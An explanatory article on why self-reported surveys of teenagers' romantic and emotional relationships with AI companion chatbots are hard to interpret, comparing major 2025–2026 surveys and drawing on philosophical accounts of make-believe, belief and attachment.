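# Measuring human-AI relationships when respondents may be joking, role-playing or sincere

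## AI companions and the problem of taking answers at face value

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for conversation that feels personal. Some companies build chatbots for this purpose, and some people use general assistants such as ChatGPT in the same way. Researchers have tried to count how many people, especially teenagers, have a friend, confidant or romantic partner of this kind. Most of their estimates rely on self-reports, and they vary widely. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a survey for the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, reported that 72% of US teenagers aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion at least once. In a Pew Research Center survey of the same age group about five months later, 16% said they had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, *How Teens Use and View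 AI*, 2026). Much of the gap arises because the two surveys asked different questions, but even with perfectly worded questions, it can be unclear what a given answer means.

A hypothetical 15-year-old, Ben, is filling in an online survey. One item lists kinds of relationship a person might have with an AI, and he ticks "romantic relationship". The data file now has a 1 in that column, which could have several different explanations.

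Ben may have found the question ridiculous and ticked the box to amuse the friend beside him. Survey researchers call someone who deliberately gives false, usually extreme answers for fun a mischievous responder. Or he may have reached the fortieth question and clicked down the page without reading. That would make him a careless responder, who doesn't intend to deceive and could just as easily have clicked "no".

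In another version, Ben spends his evenings on Character.AI, an app where users talk with AI-powered characters. He is writing a long story there in which his smuggler courts a ship's captain. He knows the captain isn't real, but he answered with the story's romance in mind. This is role-play, conversation in which the user knowingly acts out a character or a story with the chatbot, and his answer is playful. Whether it is an error depends on what the researcher wanted to count.

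Ben's tick may instead be a sincere answer. In that case, he talks to the same chatbot every night, goes to it when he is upset, and was miserable during the week the service was down. He has formed an attachment, an emotional bond in which a person seeks closeness and comfort and is distressed by separation or loss. The difference between this Ben and the one with the smuggler is less clear than it looks. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions that a classifier had judged likely to come from teenagers. Role-play helped shape the relationships in those posts, and users who knew that the AI was artificial still described guilt, obligation and grief.

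Now add Nadia, also 15, who has had such a bond for a year and ticks "no". Her classmates make jokes about people with AI boyfriends, and she does not quite believe that the survey is anonymous. Hers is a concealed answer, a product of social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good and to hide those that embarrass. (If she ticks "no" only because "romantic" is not her word for it, she is hiding nothing, and the question has missed her.)

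Someone who has Ben the joker in mind will expect the true figure to be lower than the reported one, and someone who has Nadia in mind will expect it to be higher. Neither can be sure without knowing how common each kind of answer is. Let *p* be the true share of teenagers with a romantic bond to an AI, *m* the share of those teenagers who answer "no", and *f* the share of everyone else who answer "yes". The survey will then report

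*r* = *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of teenagers who have a bond with an AI companion hide it, and 2% of the others falsely report one. If 30 teenagers in 1,000 have a bond, 21 of them report it and about 19 of the other 970 falsely report one. The survey estimate is then 4% when the true rate is 3%, and almost half of the "yes" answers are false. If 100 in 1,000 have a bond, 70 of them report it and 18 of the other 900 falsely report one, so the estimate is 8.8% when the true rate is 10%. The same rates of misreporting therefore produce an overestimate in the first case and an underestimate in the second.

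With these rates, the two errors cancel when the true share is 6.25%. Among 1,600 teenagers, 100 have a bond, 30 of them hide it, and 30 of the other 1,500 falsely claim one, so the total is still 100. But if a researcher then studied whether the 100 who said "yes" were lonelier than their classmates, for example, that group would include 30 people with no such bond and miss 30 who have one. False claims distort results most when what is being measured is rare, because almost everybody could make one. For this reason, the Pew Research Center has warned of large errors on rare attitudes and behaviours in surveys that attract people who do not try to answer truthfully.

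### Which products count

Some products, such as Replika, Nomi and Character.AI, are designed as companions. They offer a personality to talk to, which users can often create or customise. General assistants are harder to classify. Robb and Mann told their respondents that using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion could count, and that homework helpers and image generators did not.

Lawmakers have also had to decide which chatbots count as companions. California's law, which the Future of Privacy Forum quotes in *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, covers systems that give "adaptive, human-like responses", can meet a user's social needs, have anthropomorphic features and can sustain a relationship over many interactions. By September 2026 twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots. In *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson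 (2026) found that most of these laws, like California's, apply only to bots with humanlike features and a continuing relationship with the user. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska are broader, covering any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction". All except Hawaii's make exceptions for business bots or for narrow functions such as a limited feature of a video game. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reported that technology firms were trying to get safety rules written to exempt some of their key products.

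These laws classify products, but a survey of relationships has to classify how people use them. A count of people with accounts on companion apps would include a boy who once opened Character.AI to argue with a cartoon villain, but leave out a girl who confides in ChatGPT every night after finishing her homework with it.

### Basic survey terms

Self-report is what people say about themselves in a survey or interview, such as the box Ben ticked, rather than what someone observes, such as the log of his chats. Construct validity is the degree to which a question or scale measures what its makers say it measures. The question "Have you ever told a chatbot about your feelings?" would have poor construct validity as a measure of attachment, since a person might do that once out of curiosity.

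Prevalence is the share of a population that has a trait or does a particular thing. If 30 of every 1,000 teenagers loved a chatbot, the prevalence would be 3%. The base is the group a percentage is calculated from. If 200 of those 1,000 teenagers used AI companions, including all 30 who loved a chatbot, the prevalence among companion users would be 15%. Reports often change the base from one question to the next. Robb and Mann give some results for all 1,060 respondents and others only for the 758 who used AI companions.

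Robb and Mann drew 719 of their respondents from a probability panel, which recruits members by random sampling so that researchers can calculate the sampling error. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, builds this panel by selecting US households at random and contacting them. The other 341 respondents came from an opt-in sample, which consists of people who volunteer for surveys, usually for pay. The firm Prodege recruited them through emails, banners and similar invitations, and they were selected to fill quotas for age, sex and race or ethnicity.

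Opt-in samples have produced some notorious errors about young people. In December 2023, an opt-in poll for *The Economist* appeared to show that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. The result made international news but was almost certainly wrong, according to Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024). Random recruitment largely keeps out people who enrol to collect rewards, but it cannot stop a randomly chosen 15-year-old from joking or hiding something. The margin of error does not cover such answers either. The 4.2 percentage points that Robb and Mann give for their survey describe sampling error, and they note that surveys may contain other, unmeasured errors.

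### Why teenagers are the most studied and the hardest to survey

Researchers concentrate on teenagers partly because adolescents are working out who they are, their friendships are changing, and they are learning to deal with frustration and conflict. Namvarpour and colleagues point out that a companion that is always available and never judges might help a young person rehearse difficult conversations, but might equally make it easier to avoid them. Public alarm has also drawn attention to this age group, especially after the suicide of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had developed an emotional attachment to an AI companion.

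Researchers usually reach teenagers through their parents. Pew's contractor recruited its 1,458 teenagers through parents who already belonged to a probability panel, so a girl in Nadia's position would have received the survey through the people she might least want to find out. Parents' reports are no substitute for teenagers' own answers, because parents in the same study reported less chatbot use by their children than the teenagers did. Many children also keep bad experiences with chatbots private. In Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), more than half of the 9- to 17-year-olds who had seen something inappropriate from a chatbot said they had not told a trusted adult the last time it happened. This is evidence that children withhold such experiences from parents and teachers, but only indirect evidence that they would withhold them from a survey.

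Even age is uncertain, because people have reasons to claim to be older or younger than they are. Character.AI announced that it would remove open-ended chat for under-18s from November 2025, but the complaint in the Kentucky Attorney General's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026) alleges that children get round the restriction by entering a false birthdate. The company's own records may therefore list some teenagers as adults. On paid survey panels, people can have reason to say they are younger, because researchers want young respondents. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, asked an opt-in sample of US adults questions whose honest answer was almost certainly "no", such as whether they had visited the International Space Station. Those who said "yes" disproportionately claimed to be 18 to 29. Mercer attributes this to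 insincere respondents pretending to be young, and he warns against concluding that young people answer badly. The sample contained only adults, so we can only guess whether samples of 13- to 17-year-olds have the same problem to the same degree.

Researchers who study what teenagers write online don't need a questionnaire, but they still can't be sure of the writers' ages. Namvarpour and colleagues used a language model to classify, from the text of each post, whether a 13- to 17-year-old had probably written it. In a test on 1,000 posts, the model was usually right when it labelled a post as a teenager's, but it missed about a quarter of the posts that belonged in that group.

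### Who uses the figures and what errors cost

Legislators quote such numbers when they argue for bans. The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would ban companies from providing AI companions to minors. Introducing it, Senator Josh Hawley said that more than seventy percent of American children were using "these AI products", and his cosponsor Chris Murphy said that nearly 70 percent of teenagers were turning to chatbots as a substitute for friendship, according to *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025). Both numbers resemble the Common Sense figure. But that figure counts 13- to 17-year-olds who had ever used a companion, even once, and does not show that they used it as a substitute for friendship. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator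 Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2026).

The difference between play and belief also matters in law. In October 2026, New York's governor signed a statute that prohibits companion chatbots from suggesting to a child that they are real people with emotions, or that they have an actual relationship with the child. A character in Ben's smuggling story might do so often. In ABC News's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum says that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined and leave unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends. The Kentucky complaint alleges that Character.AI exploits children's inability to tell real friends from artificial ones. A ticked box on a survey cannot establish how many children are in fact unable to tell the difference.

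Schools and parents get the survey results second-hand, along with advice. The California School Boards Association relayed the Common Sense results to educators in *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*. Robb and Mann advise schools to train staff to notice students who talk about AI companions as "real friends", and parents to watch for a child who prefers a companion to people. Companies also need estimates, because California passed legislation in September 2026 requiring chatbot developers to assess the risks their models pose to children and submit to an independent audit. A developer that takes denials at face value could understate those risks without lying.

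If the reported figure is too high, it will probably lead to restrictions that do little good. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warns that moral panic and blanket bans could cut children off from useful tools. At home, a parent might take away a chatbot that a teenager uses only to write stories as a hobby. Counsellors and teachers would also spread their attention over many teenagers who don't need it.

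If the figure is too low, teenagers like Nadia get no help, because governments and companies that believe hardly any teenagers are attached see little reason to provide it. This should worry supporters of a ban as much as its opponents, since a ban also ends existing relationships. When a company withdraws a chatbot from minors, a boy who was using it to write a story loses a pastime, but a girl who was attached to it may grieve. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend emotional as well as technical support for users who leave.

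## What "I have an AI girlfriend" can mean

The boy who would lose a pastime and the girl who would grieve may have ticked the same box on a survey. Philosophers have studied a closely related question about what people mean when they say a chatbot is conscious. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, lists ten attitudes that could underlie this claim and orders them roughly by commitment. Practical commitment is a person's readiness to keep making the claim. Epistemic commitment is how far they treat it as true when they reason and make decisions, and how firmly they hold it against contrary evidence.

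### Ten attitudes behind one claim

People can say that a chatbot is conscious without treating this as true at all. In strategic pretence, the speaker makes the claim to gain something and quickly retracts it if challenged. Peters's example is the company behind Replika, which markets its chatbot as an "empathetic friend" but states on a help page that it is not sentient. In conformist affirmation, the respondent gives the answer that seems expected. In allegiance affirmation, the respondent makes the claim to show loyalty to a group, such as a forum of Replika fans. Researchers who study political surveys call this expressive responding. Peters cites their finding that people often misreport their beliefs to show support for a party. The example given is of US conservatives who told pollsters that Barack Obama was the Antichrist but didn't then panic.

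Two more attitudes fall short of belief. In imaginative affirmation, a user treats the claim as true within a game, as people do with cartoon characters, and may still believe the opposite. Acceptance, a notion Peters takes from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, is a policy of reasoning from a claim without judging it to be true. Scientists accept Newtonian mechanics in this sense when they use it as an approximation. As a precaution, someone might likewise accept that a chatbot is conscious, reasoning that mistreating a conscious being would be worse than being kind to a machine.

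The remaining five are beliefs or close to it. A person with an in-between belief sincerely says that the chatbot is conscious, but links it with words like "unaware" in a quick word-association test. An unbiased belief follows the evidence. A first-time user who knows little about AI may reasonably infer a mind from humanlike conversation, and will drop the belief once someone explains how the system works. A user with a biased belief explains away the counterevidence, perhaps because the belief is comforting. Peters reserves the term delusion for convictions that are almost immune to evidence and damage the person's life. A non-bizarre delusion is implausible but possible. For instance, a user may remain convinced that a chatbot loves them even as this belief ends their marriage. A bizarre delusion is more fantastical and may involve a godlike AI.

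Peters deliberately excludes careless answers from the taxonomy, which doesn't include jokes either. Strategic pretence is the closest category to joking, but a teenager who ticks a box to amuse his friend doesn't need anyone to believe him. A survey researcher who uses the taxonomy has to add categories for careless answers and jokes.

### Claims about the chatbot and claims about oneself

Peters notes that much of the analysis applies to other human qualities that people attribute to AI, but does not examine claims of friendship or love. How far it applies to those claims depends on the sentence. Someone could say "She loves me" with any of the ten attitudes, because it is a claim about the chatbot, whereas "I love her" is about the speaker. He might still be joking or showing off, but if he is sincere, the sentence can be true even if the chatbot has no inner life, just as a fan can love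 a singer who has never heard of him. "I have an AI girlfriend" can involve both kinds of claim, because people disagree about whether a girlfriend has to be able to love you back.

Some of the attitudes also work differently when the subject is love. Peters suggests that conformity makes people more likely to say that chatbots are conscious, since the media often describe them in psychological terms. On a question about romance, conformity would make someone like Nadia, whose classmates mock people with AI boyfriends, more likely to answer "no", but it would have the opposite effect in a group of friends who all claim to have an AI girlfriend. Acceptance seems to fit love better than it fits consciousness. A teenager can decide to treat a chatbot as his girlfriend, say good night to her and turn down dates, without forming any view about whether she has feelings. Human relationships also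 consist partly of such decisions.

A larger gap is that Peters grades how firmly people hold a claim about the chatbot, not how much they depend on it. Someone who has never believed the chatbot is conscious could still be heartbroken to lose it.

### Ironic and unironic anthropomorphism

Shevlin's *All too human?* draws a simpler distinction, between ironic and unironic anthropomorphism. Anthropomorphism means attributing human mental states to something that isn't human. It is ironic when people don't literally mean it, as in a game of make-believe, and unironic when they do, as when a caller mistakes an automated telephone service for a human operator. In practice, Shevlin adds, users' attitudes probably lie on a continuum between the two.

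Shevlin thinks many users mean what they say about their companions. Part of his evidence is how Replika users reacted when the company suspended erotic role-play in early 2023. One of them said, "They took away my best friend". This is good evidence of grief, but weak evidence that the user thought Replika had a mind. Peters similarly argues that Sewell Setzer's death is hard to explain unless he at least implicitly believed his chatbot was conscious. But people can be strongly attached to a chatbot without believing that it is conscious.

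Shevlin's other main example is more convincing. Blake Lemoine, who worked on Google's Responsible AI team, claimed that the company's LaMDA model was sentient and deserved legal representation. He probably meant it, because the claim was about the system's own interests and he lost his job for making it.

### Make-believe and depiction

The philosopher Kendall Walton developed the best-known theory of make-believe in *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990). If children agree that tree stumps are bears, a stump behind a bush is a bear in their game even if none of them has noticed it. Walton calls such an object a prop, and he treats novels, paintings and films as props in games that adults play. A chatbot that plays a ship's captain fits the theory well, although it is an unusual prop because it also generates half of the story.

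Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, use a similar idea to explain why people chat with robots they know are machines. They argue that people see a robot, like a puppet, as a depiction of a character. A visitor to Florence can see Michelangelo's *David* as a block of marble, a statue of a man, or David preparing to fight Goliath. Similarly, a robot is machinery that forms a figure, which depicts a character. People engage with the character while remaining aware of the machine. They can also decline to engage with the character. When Aibo, Sony's robot dog, asked participants in one experiment how they were, some replied politely, but one told it to go straight instead of answering. Clark and Fischer's examples include voice assistants such as Siri, and a companion chatbot with a name and a personality seems to belong in the same category.

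Clark and Fischer use this account to explain some strange answers from young people. In a 2012 study by Kahn and colleagues, 90 participants aged 9 to 15 spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. Afterwards, 60% said Robovie had feelings, but 89% said a person could sell it. Clark and Fischer say "Robovie" can refer to the character, who might have feelings, or to the machine, which has a price. "My AI girlfriend" is ambiguous in the same way. If you ask a teenager whether his AI girlfriend is kind, he will probably tell you about the character, but if you ask what she costs, he will tell you about the app.

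Friedman and Tasimi (2023), in *The second-order problem of other minds*, reply that the same answers would make sense if the children thought Robovie was a real agent with limited abilities and rights. People buy and sell dogs without thinking that dogs are depictions. They add that it is easier to confirm that someone believes in a real agent than that someone is pretending. Someone who worries about a robot's welfare for its own sake probably believes it has a mind, but someone who doesn't worry may be pretending or may believe it has a mind that doesn't matter much.

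Another reply, *Who's there?*, holds that all social interaction involves depicting social roles. If so, playing a part with a chatbot does not set a teenager's relationship with it apart from human ones, since he would also play a part on a first date. Other critics objected that people's emotions towards robots are real. Clark and Fischer (2023) accept this in *On depicting social agents* and argue that their theory predicts it, because an emotion can be real even when its source is fictional.

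They also warn that people who attribute a mind to a gadget in a survey are often speaking metaphorically, and would say "no" if asked whether it literally had one. Metaphor can't explain every such result. In a study by Colombatto and Fleming that Shevlin describes, two-thirds of respondents at least partly agreed that ChatGPT was "an experiencer". They had just read a passage explaining that people have an inner life and that thermostats and bread machines do not, so they were less likely to be speaking metaphorically. Some may still have given the answer they thought the researchers expected.

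### Playful and attached at once

A user can be both playing and attached, because people often have real feelings about things they know to be fictional. In one experiment that Clark and Fischer cite, 150 undergraduate women watched a five-minute clip from the film *Steel Magnolias* in which a mother grieves for her daughter. About 20% of them cried and the rest showed bodily changes consistent with sadness, though presumably they all knew the scene was acted.

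Philosophers call this the paradox of fiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imagination* sets it out as three statements that are plausible separately but can't all be true:

1. People feel genuine emotions towards fictional characters.
2. People do not believe that those characters exist.
3. People do not feel genuine emotions towards things they do not believe exist.

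The most popular solutions involve rejecting the third statement and, according to *Attending Emotionally to Fiction*, accepting that merely imagining something can cause real emotions. If this is right, people can have real feelings while playing.

Walton instead rejects the first statement. He thinks that audiences have "quasi-emotions", which they imagine to be genuine (Stock, 2006, *Thoughts on the 'Paradox' of Fiction*). He means only that the experience isn't ordinary pity or fear, not that it is less intense or that people fake their tears. This supports the idea that a playful user is not really attached, but only for events inside the story. If the captain drowns in Ben's smuggling story, Ben's sadness is about something fictional, and Walton would call it quasi-sadness. If the company closes the app, Ben loses something that did exist, the conversation he had every night. He can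 be sad about that in the ordinary way without believing that the captain was ever alive.

A better objection is that films and chatbots lead to different behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotional Responses to Fiction* points out that a theatregoer who feels strongly about Mercutio's death in *Romeo and Juliet* does not challenge his killer to a duel. People who use companions do act on their feelings, by staying up late to talk and going to the chatbot when they are upset. This suggests that crying at a film is a poor model for a year-long bond, but the users may still be pretending. Clark and Fischer note that when someone plays football with a robot, the character is imaginary but the ball and the kicks are real. Similarly, a girl who tells an imaginary captain about a bad day at school really has put the day into words, and may really feel better.

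Owners of Aibo, a robot dog, are a closer comparison than filmgoers. On an online forum, one owner called the dog part of the family, and others said that they cared about it or that it cheered them up. Yet 75% of the forum's posts contained words such as "toy", "battery" or "computer". The posts show that both attitudes existed in the same community, though not that every attached owner also thought of Aibo as a machine.

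Attachment theory doesn't require a belief in the other party's mind either. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) lists closeness, comfort, distress at separation, and drawing confidence from the bond to do other things as signs of attachment. People can form attachments to objects they don't think are conscious. De Freitas does expect stronger attachments when a companion seems sentient, and Peters argues that it is easier to feel loved by a chatbot if you think it can love. Belief and attachment may therefore often occur together, but measuring one does not measure the other.

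### Three questions and five teenagers

"Playful or attached?" is therefore a bad question. It is better to ask three separate ones:

- **Is the report truthful?** The respondent is describing something that he actually does, in words he thinks are fair. By this standard, a boy who writes a romance with a chatbot and calls the character his girlfriend may be telling the truth.
- **Does the user believe that the AI has feelings?** Shevlin's distinction and most of Peters's taxonomy concern this question.
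- **Would losing it hurt?** The relevant hurt is grief or longing, and not just the irritation people feel when a favourite game shuts down. Scales of attachment ask about this in more detail.

Five hypothetical 15-year-olds all tick "I have an AI girlfriend". Jonah has never used a companion app and thinks the question is hilarious. Amir writes a space romance with a chatbot twice a week and would switch to another hobby if it disappeared. Felix began with a story like Amir's. He knows his girlfriend is software, but he talks to her every night and would be miserable without her. Leo downloaded an app three days ago. The chatbot says she likes him, he sees no reason to doubt it, and he will probably have forgotten her by next week. Maya has been with her AI girlfriend for a year, is sure she is loved, and thinks people who deny it just don't know her.

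| | Truthful? | Believes the AI has feelings? | Would losing it hurt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonah | No | No | No |
| Amir | Yes | No | No |
| Felix | Yes | No | Yes |
| Leo | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maya | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A survey with only this item would count five teenagers as having an AI girlfriend. Four of them have something they could fairly call that, two believe the chatbot has feelings, and two are attached. Only Maya fits the picture many adults have in mind when they read the result. Felix would have no good answer to "Are you playing or are you attached?" because he is doing both.

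Researchers can distinguish Jonah from the rest by asking him to describe his last conversation with the AI girlfriend he says he has. He might make one up, so it would be better to check for a chat history, which he wouldn't have.

To tell Felix from Maya, an interviewer could ask, "If you deleted the app, would that be bad for her, or only for you?" Felix would say only for him, while Maya would say it would be bad for her girlfriend too. Friedman and Tasimi regard that kind of concern as evidence of belief in a real agent. Leo would probably agree with Maya, and Amir with Felix. If the interviewer then explained how chatbots work, Maya would be more likely than Leo to argue. Leo might well change his mind, which would show that his belief was what Peters calls unbiased.

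The interviewer still has to distinguish Amir from Felix, and Leo from Maya. She could ask what they did the last time they were upset, and what the first week without their AI girlfriend would be like. Felix and Maya would have gone to the chatbot for comfort and would expect to miss her badly. Amir might say that he'd be annoyed about losing his story, and Leo might not remember her name. If the service went down for a week, their behaviour would be better evidence than their predictions.

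### Users who do not know, and users who change

Real teenagers may find these questions much harder to answer. Rueben (2023) points out in *Meta-cognition about social robots could be difficult* that a survey item may be the first thing to make a person think about how they see a robot. Some people may also take a question as an invitation to play along, while others answer about the machine. Felix might say "of course" when asked whether his girlfriend loves him, because she does in the story. The Robovie study suggests that such difficulties are common. In that study, 38% of the participants would not commit to saying whether the robot was a living being, and one called it "half living, half not".

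Adding the word "literally" to the question might stop Felix from playing along, but it wouldn't help someone who has no settled view. Researchers should let respondents say that they are unsure and treat that answer as a finding, since it may accurately describe an in-between belief. They can't simply infer belief from behaviour. Peters suggests that a user who feels guilty after insulting a chatbot may have an implicit belief that it is conscious, even while sincerely denying it. But Clark says he shouts "Watch out!" at characters in crime films on television without thinking they can hear him. Uncertainty about belief matters less for the other two questions, because a user who doesn't know whether his girlfriend has feelings can still show that he talks to her and say whether he would miss her.

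Attitudes may also change over time. A film ends after two hours, but a story with a chatbot can go on for years. Carroll (2023), in *When Pinocchio becomes a real boy*, argues that interactive technologies merge the character with the prop, which might make it harder to keep the game separate from the rest of life. Namvarpour and colleagues' finding that role-play helped shape teenagers' relationships with AI companions fits this idea, but posts collected from many people can't show how often a game turns into a bond. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same users all three questions more than once. Amir could become like Felix over a year without changing his mind about what the chatbot is, and a study that asked only about belief would miss the change.

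## Wording the question and defining an AI companion

Surveys of teenagers mostly ask what they have used a chatbot for. Amir, Felix and Maya could all answer truthfully that they had used one for romance, and nobody reading the total could tell them apart. Two surveys can also produce very different totals even if every answer is true, because the researchers worded their questions differently, asked about different periods, calculated percentages from different bases or recruited different people.

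### The main surveys side by side

Three other surveys are relevant besides those from Common Sense Media and Pew. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reports a survey of US high-school students for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights nonprofit. Gallup, a polling company, and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed young people in 16 countries and released the results on 17 November 2026. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) quotes the researchers at length, and *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт* (Antipov, 2026) gives the survey's sample size and dates. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) reports a survey of US adults for Elon University.

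| Survey | Respondents | Dates | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | 1,060 US teenagers aged 13–17: 719 from a probability panel, 341 opt-in | 30 April–14 May 2025 | "How often do you interact with AI companions?" | 72% at least once; 52% a few times a month or more |
| Robb and Mann | Same | Same | "Which of the following describes how you use or view AI companions?" | 33% at least one social use; 12% emotional support; 8% romance |
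| Laird and colleagues | 1,030 US students in grades 9–12, quota sample | June–August 2025 | Whether they or a friend had used AI "to have a romantic relationship" in the past school year | 19% |
| McClain and colleagues | 1,458 US teenagers aged 13–17, probability panel | 25 September–9 October 2025 | Whether they had ever used chatbots for casual conversation, or for emotional support or advice | 16%; 12% |
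| Rainie and Husser | 4,031 US adults who use the internet, from online panels | 18–22 May 2026 | Screening questions on how often they used chatbots, and whether for emotional or social purposes | 27% |
| Gallup, in Gault and Antipov | 15,925 people aged 15–22 in 16 countries, online | 28 May–21 August 2026 | Whether they had used AI as a companion | 33% |

Common Sense Media's later survey, *AI Use by Tweens and Teens*, included children as young as 9, so its overall percentages are not comparable with those for 13- to 17-year-olds.

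### From 72% to 12%

Before answering, the teenagers in Robb and Mann's survey read a definition of AI companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". The examples included chatting about your day, talking through feelings, and role-playing with characters from a favourite show. By this definition, a girl who once asked ChatGPT how to make up with a friend has used a companion, and so has a boy who opened Character.AI to argue with a cartoon villain.

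Pew did not use the term "AI companion". McClain and colleagues instead gave teenagers a list of purposes, asked whether they had ever used chatbots for each, and left them to decide what counted as a casual conversation. The boy with the villain would more likely have ticked "for fun or entertainment", as 47% of the teenagers did. Much of what Robb and Mann call companion use may therefore be in Pew's results under another heading.

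Only 64% of the teenagers in Pew's survey said they used chatbots at all, while 72% of those in Robb and Mann's survey said they had used a companion, even though companions are a kind of chatbot and Pew's survey came later. The margins of error are 3.3 and 4.2 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the eight-point gap. Some of it may come from the tense of the question, since a teenager who tried a companion once and gave up could fairly say that he doesn't use chatbots. Robb and Mann also suggest that, despite the definition, some respondents may have counted ordinary uses, such as getting help with homework from ChatGPT. Their survey included opt-in respondents, while Pew's did not. They don't publish separate results for this group, so a reader can't check whether including them raised the total.

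The figures are lower for questions about what teenagers do with companions. A third of Robb and Mann's respondents ticked at least one of five options that the report groups as "social interaction and relationships". Of all respondents, 18% ticked conversation or social practice, 12% emotional or mental health support, 12% role-play, 9% "as a friend or best friend" and 8% romantic or flirtatious interactions. The percentages overlap because respondents could tick several options.

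At most 17% of all teenagers ticked friendship or romance, and that assumes nobody ticked both. So at least 16%, about half of the 33% total, were counted only because they practised conversation, looked for support or role-played. A boy who rehearses asking a classmate to a dance is counted the same as a girl who calls the chatbot her best friend.

The same question had an option for seeing companions "as a tool or program", which 46% ticked. Robb and Mann write that nearly half of teenagers view companions primarily as tools, but respondents could tick several answers and weren't asked which was the main one. Since 33% chose "none of these", at most 67% can have ticked either the tool option or a social use. The two add up to 79%, so at least 12% of all teenagers must have ticked both. More than a third of the social users therefore also ticked the tool option, as Felix would have.

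Emotional support is the only purpose that both surveys asked about in similar words, and both found 12%. The exact match is partly luck, given the margins of error and because Pew's item also covered advice. Still, it suggests that American teenagers in 2025 answered fairly consistently, and that most of the gap between 72% and 12% comes from comparing any use of a broadly defined product with use for one particular purpose.

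The definition may even affect whether boys or girls appear to use AI companions more. In Robb and Mann's survey, 75% of girls and 69% of boys had used a companion at least once. But the Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens in the U.S., Brazil, and France Use AI Chatbots*, which discusses a survey of nearly 2,850 teenagers in late 2025, identifies boys and daily users as the adolescents who use AI in more personal, social and emotional ways. These results may not conflict, since the surveys did not cover the same countries. The same pattern would also appear if more girls had tried a companion but more boys used one every night.

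### Ever, lately and every day

Pew's items asked about "ever" using a companion, as the other survey did, so the gap between the two surveys can't be explained by one counting everybody who had ever tried a companion and the other counting only regular users.

In the Common Sense survey, 72% of teenagers had used a companion, but that figure includes the 20% of teenagers who did so less than a few times a month. About 34% of all teenagers used one at least a few times a week, including 13% who did so daily. Users most often said they used companions because they were entertaining (30%) or because they were curious about the technology (28%), and curiosity could explain some of the infrequent use.

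Another weakness of an "ever" question is that the answer can't go back to "no" when someone stops. A teenager who lost access to open-ended chat on Character.AI in November 2025 could truthfully keep answering "yes" for the rest of his life. The Common Sense, CDT and Pew surveys all took place before that change. If someone repeated them now to find out whether the restriction had reduced companion use, "ever" questions would be almost useless. Laird and colleagues limited their question to the past school year, and Rainie and Husser asked which ways people had used AI in the past six months. A shorter period also relies less on memory, although it will miss people who use a companion only during difficult times.

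### Four figures of 33%

The figure 33% has four meanings in these results. In the Common Sense survey, it is the share of all teenagers who ticked a social use, and also the share who ticked "none of these". It is also the share of *companion users* who had chosen to talk to an AI companion instead of a person about something important or serious. Gallup's 33% is the share of young people in 16 countries who had used AI as a companion.

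The result about serious conversations sounds similar to the one about social uses, but it is about 24% when recalculated for all teenagers. Just over half of those teenagers had such conversations only once or twice, and about 11% of all teenagers had them occasionally or frequently.

A percentage can also be calculated from too wide a group. Robb and Mann report that 31% of teenagers find conversations with AI companions at least as satisfying as those with real-life friends. That figure covers all respondents, including the 28% who had never used a companion. Only 2% left the question blank, so at least a quarter of respondents rated conversations they had never had. Some of them were presumably among the 67% who found such conversations less satisfying, which makes it hard to know how satisfied the users are.

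### Having a companion and using one

Gault describes Gallup's finding in two ways, writing in one place that 33% of young people "said they had an AI companion" and in another that they had used AI as a companion. Antipov describes them as using it for friendly conversation. Having a companion suggests something ongoing, whereas using AI as a companion could describe a single evening. Neither article gives the wording that respondents saw, so the figure is best read in the weaker sense, as the share who had used AI as a companion at least once.

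Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports a similar result from Young Life, a Christian youth organisation. More than a third of the adolescents and young adults it surveyed in 11 countries said they had an AI companion, and most of those found it easier to confide in the software than in some friends or relatives. Although both international surveys found a figure of about a third, they do not necessarily confirm each other, because their samples differ and their questions may too. If one asked about having a companion and the other about using AI as one, the second figure should be higher.

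Gallup's figure is also an average across very different countries. In the United States, Canada and Britain, about 20% of respondents used AI at least once a day, compared with almost 40% in Brazil and around 35% in Japan and Italy. If companion use follows general use, the American figure is probably below 33%. Ratings of the relationships varied even more. Almost half of the Australians with an AI companion rated the relationship as high quality, but only 12% of the Poles did. The word for "companion" may have warmer connotations in some languages than in others, which would change both who says "yes" and how they rate the relationship.

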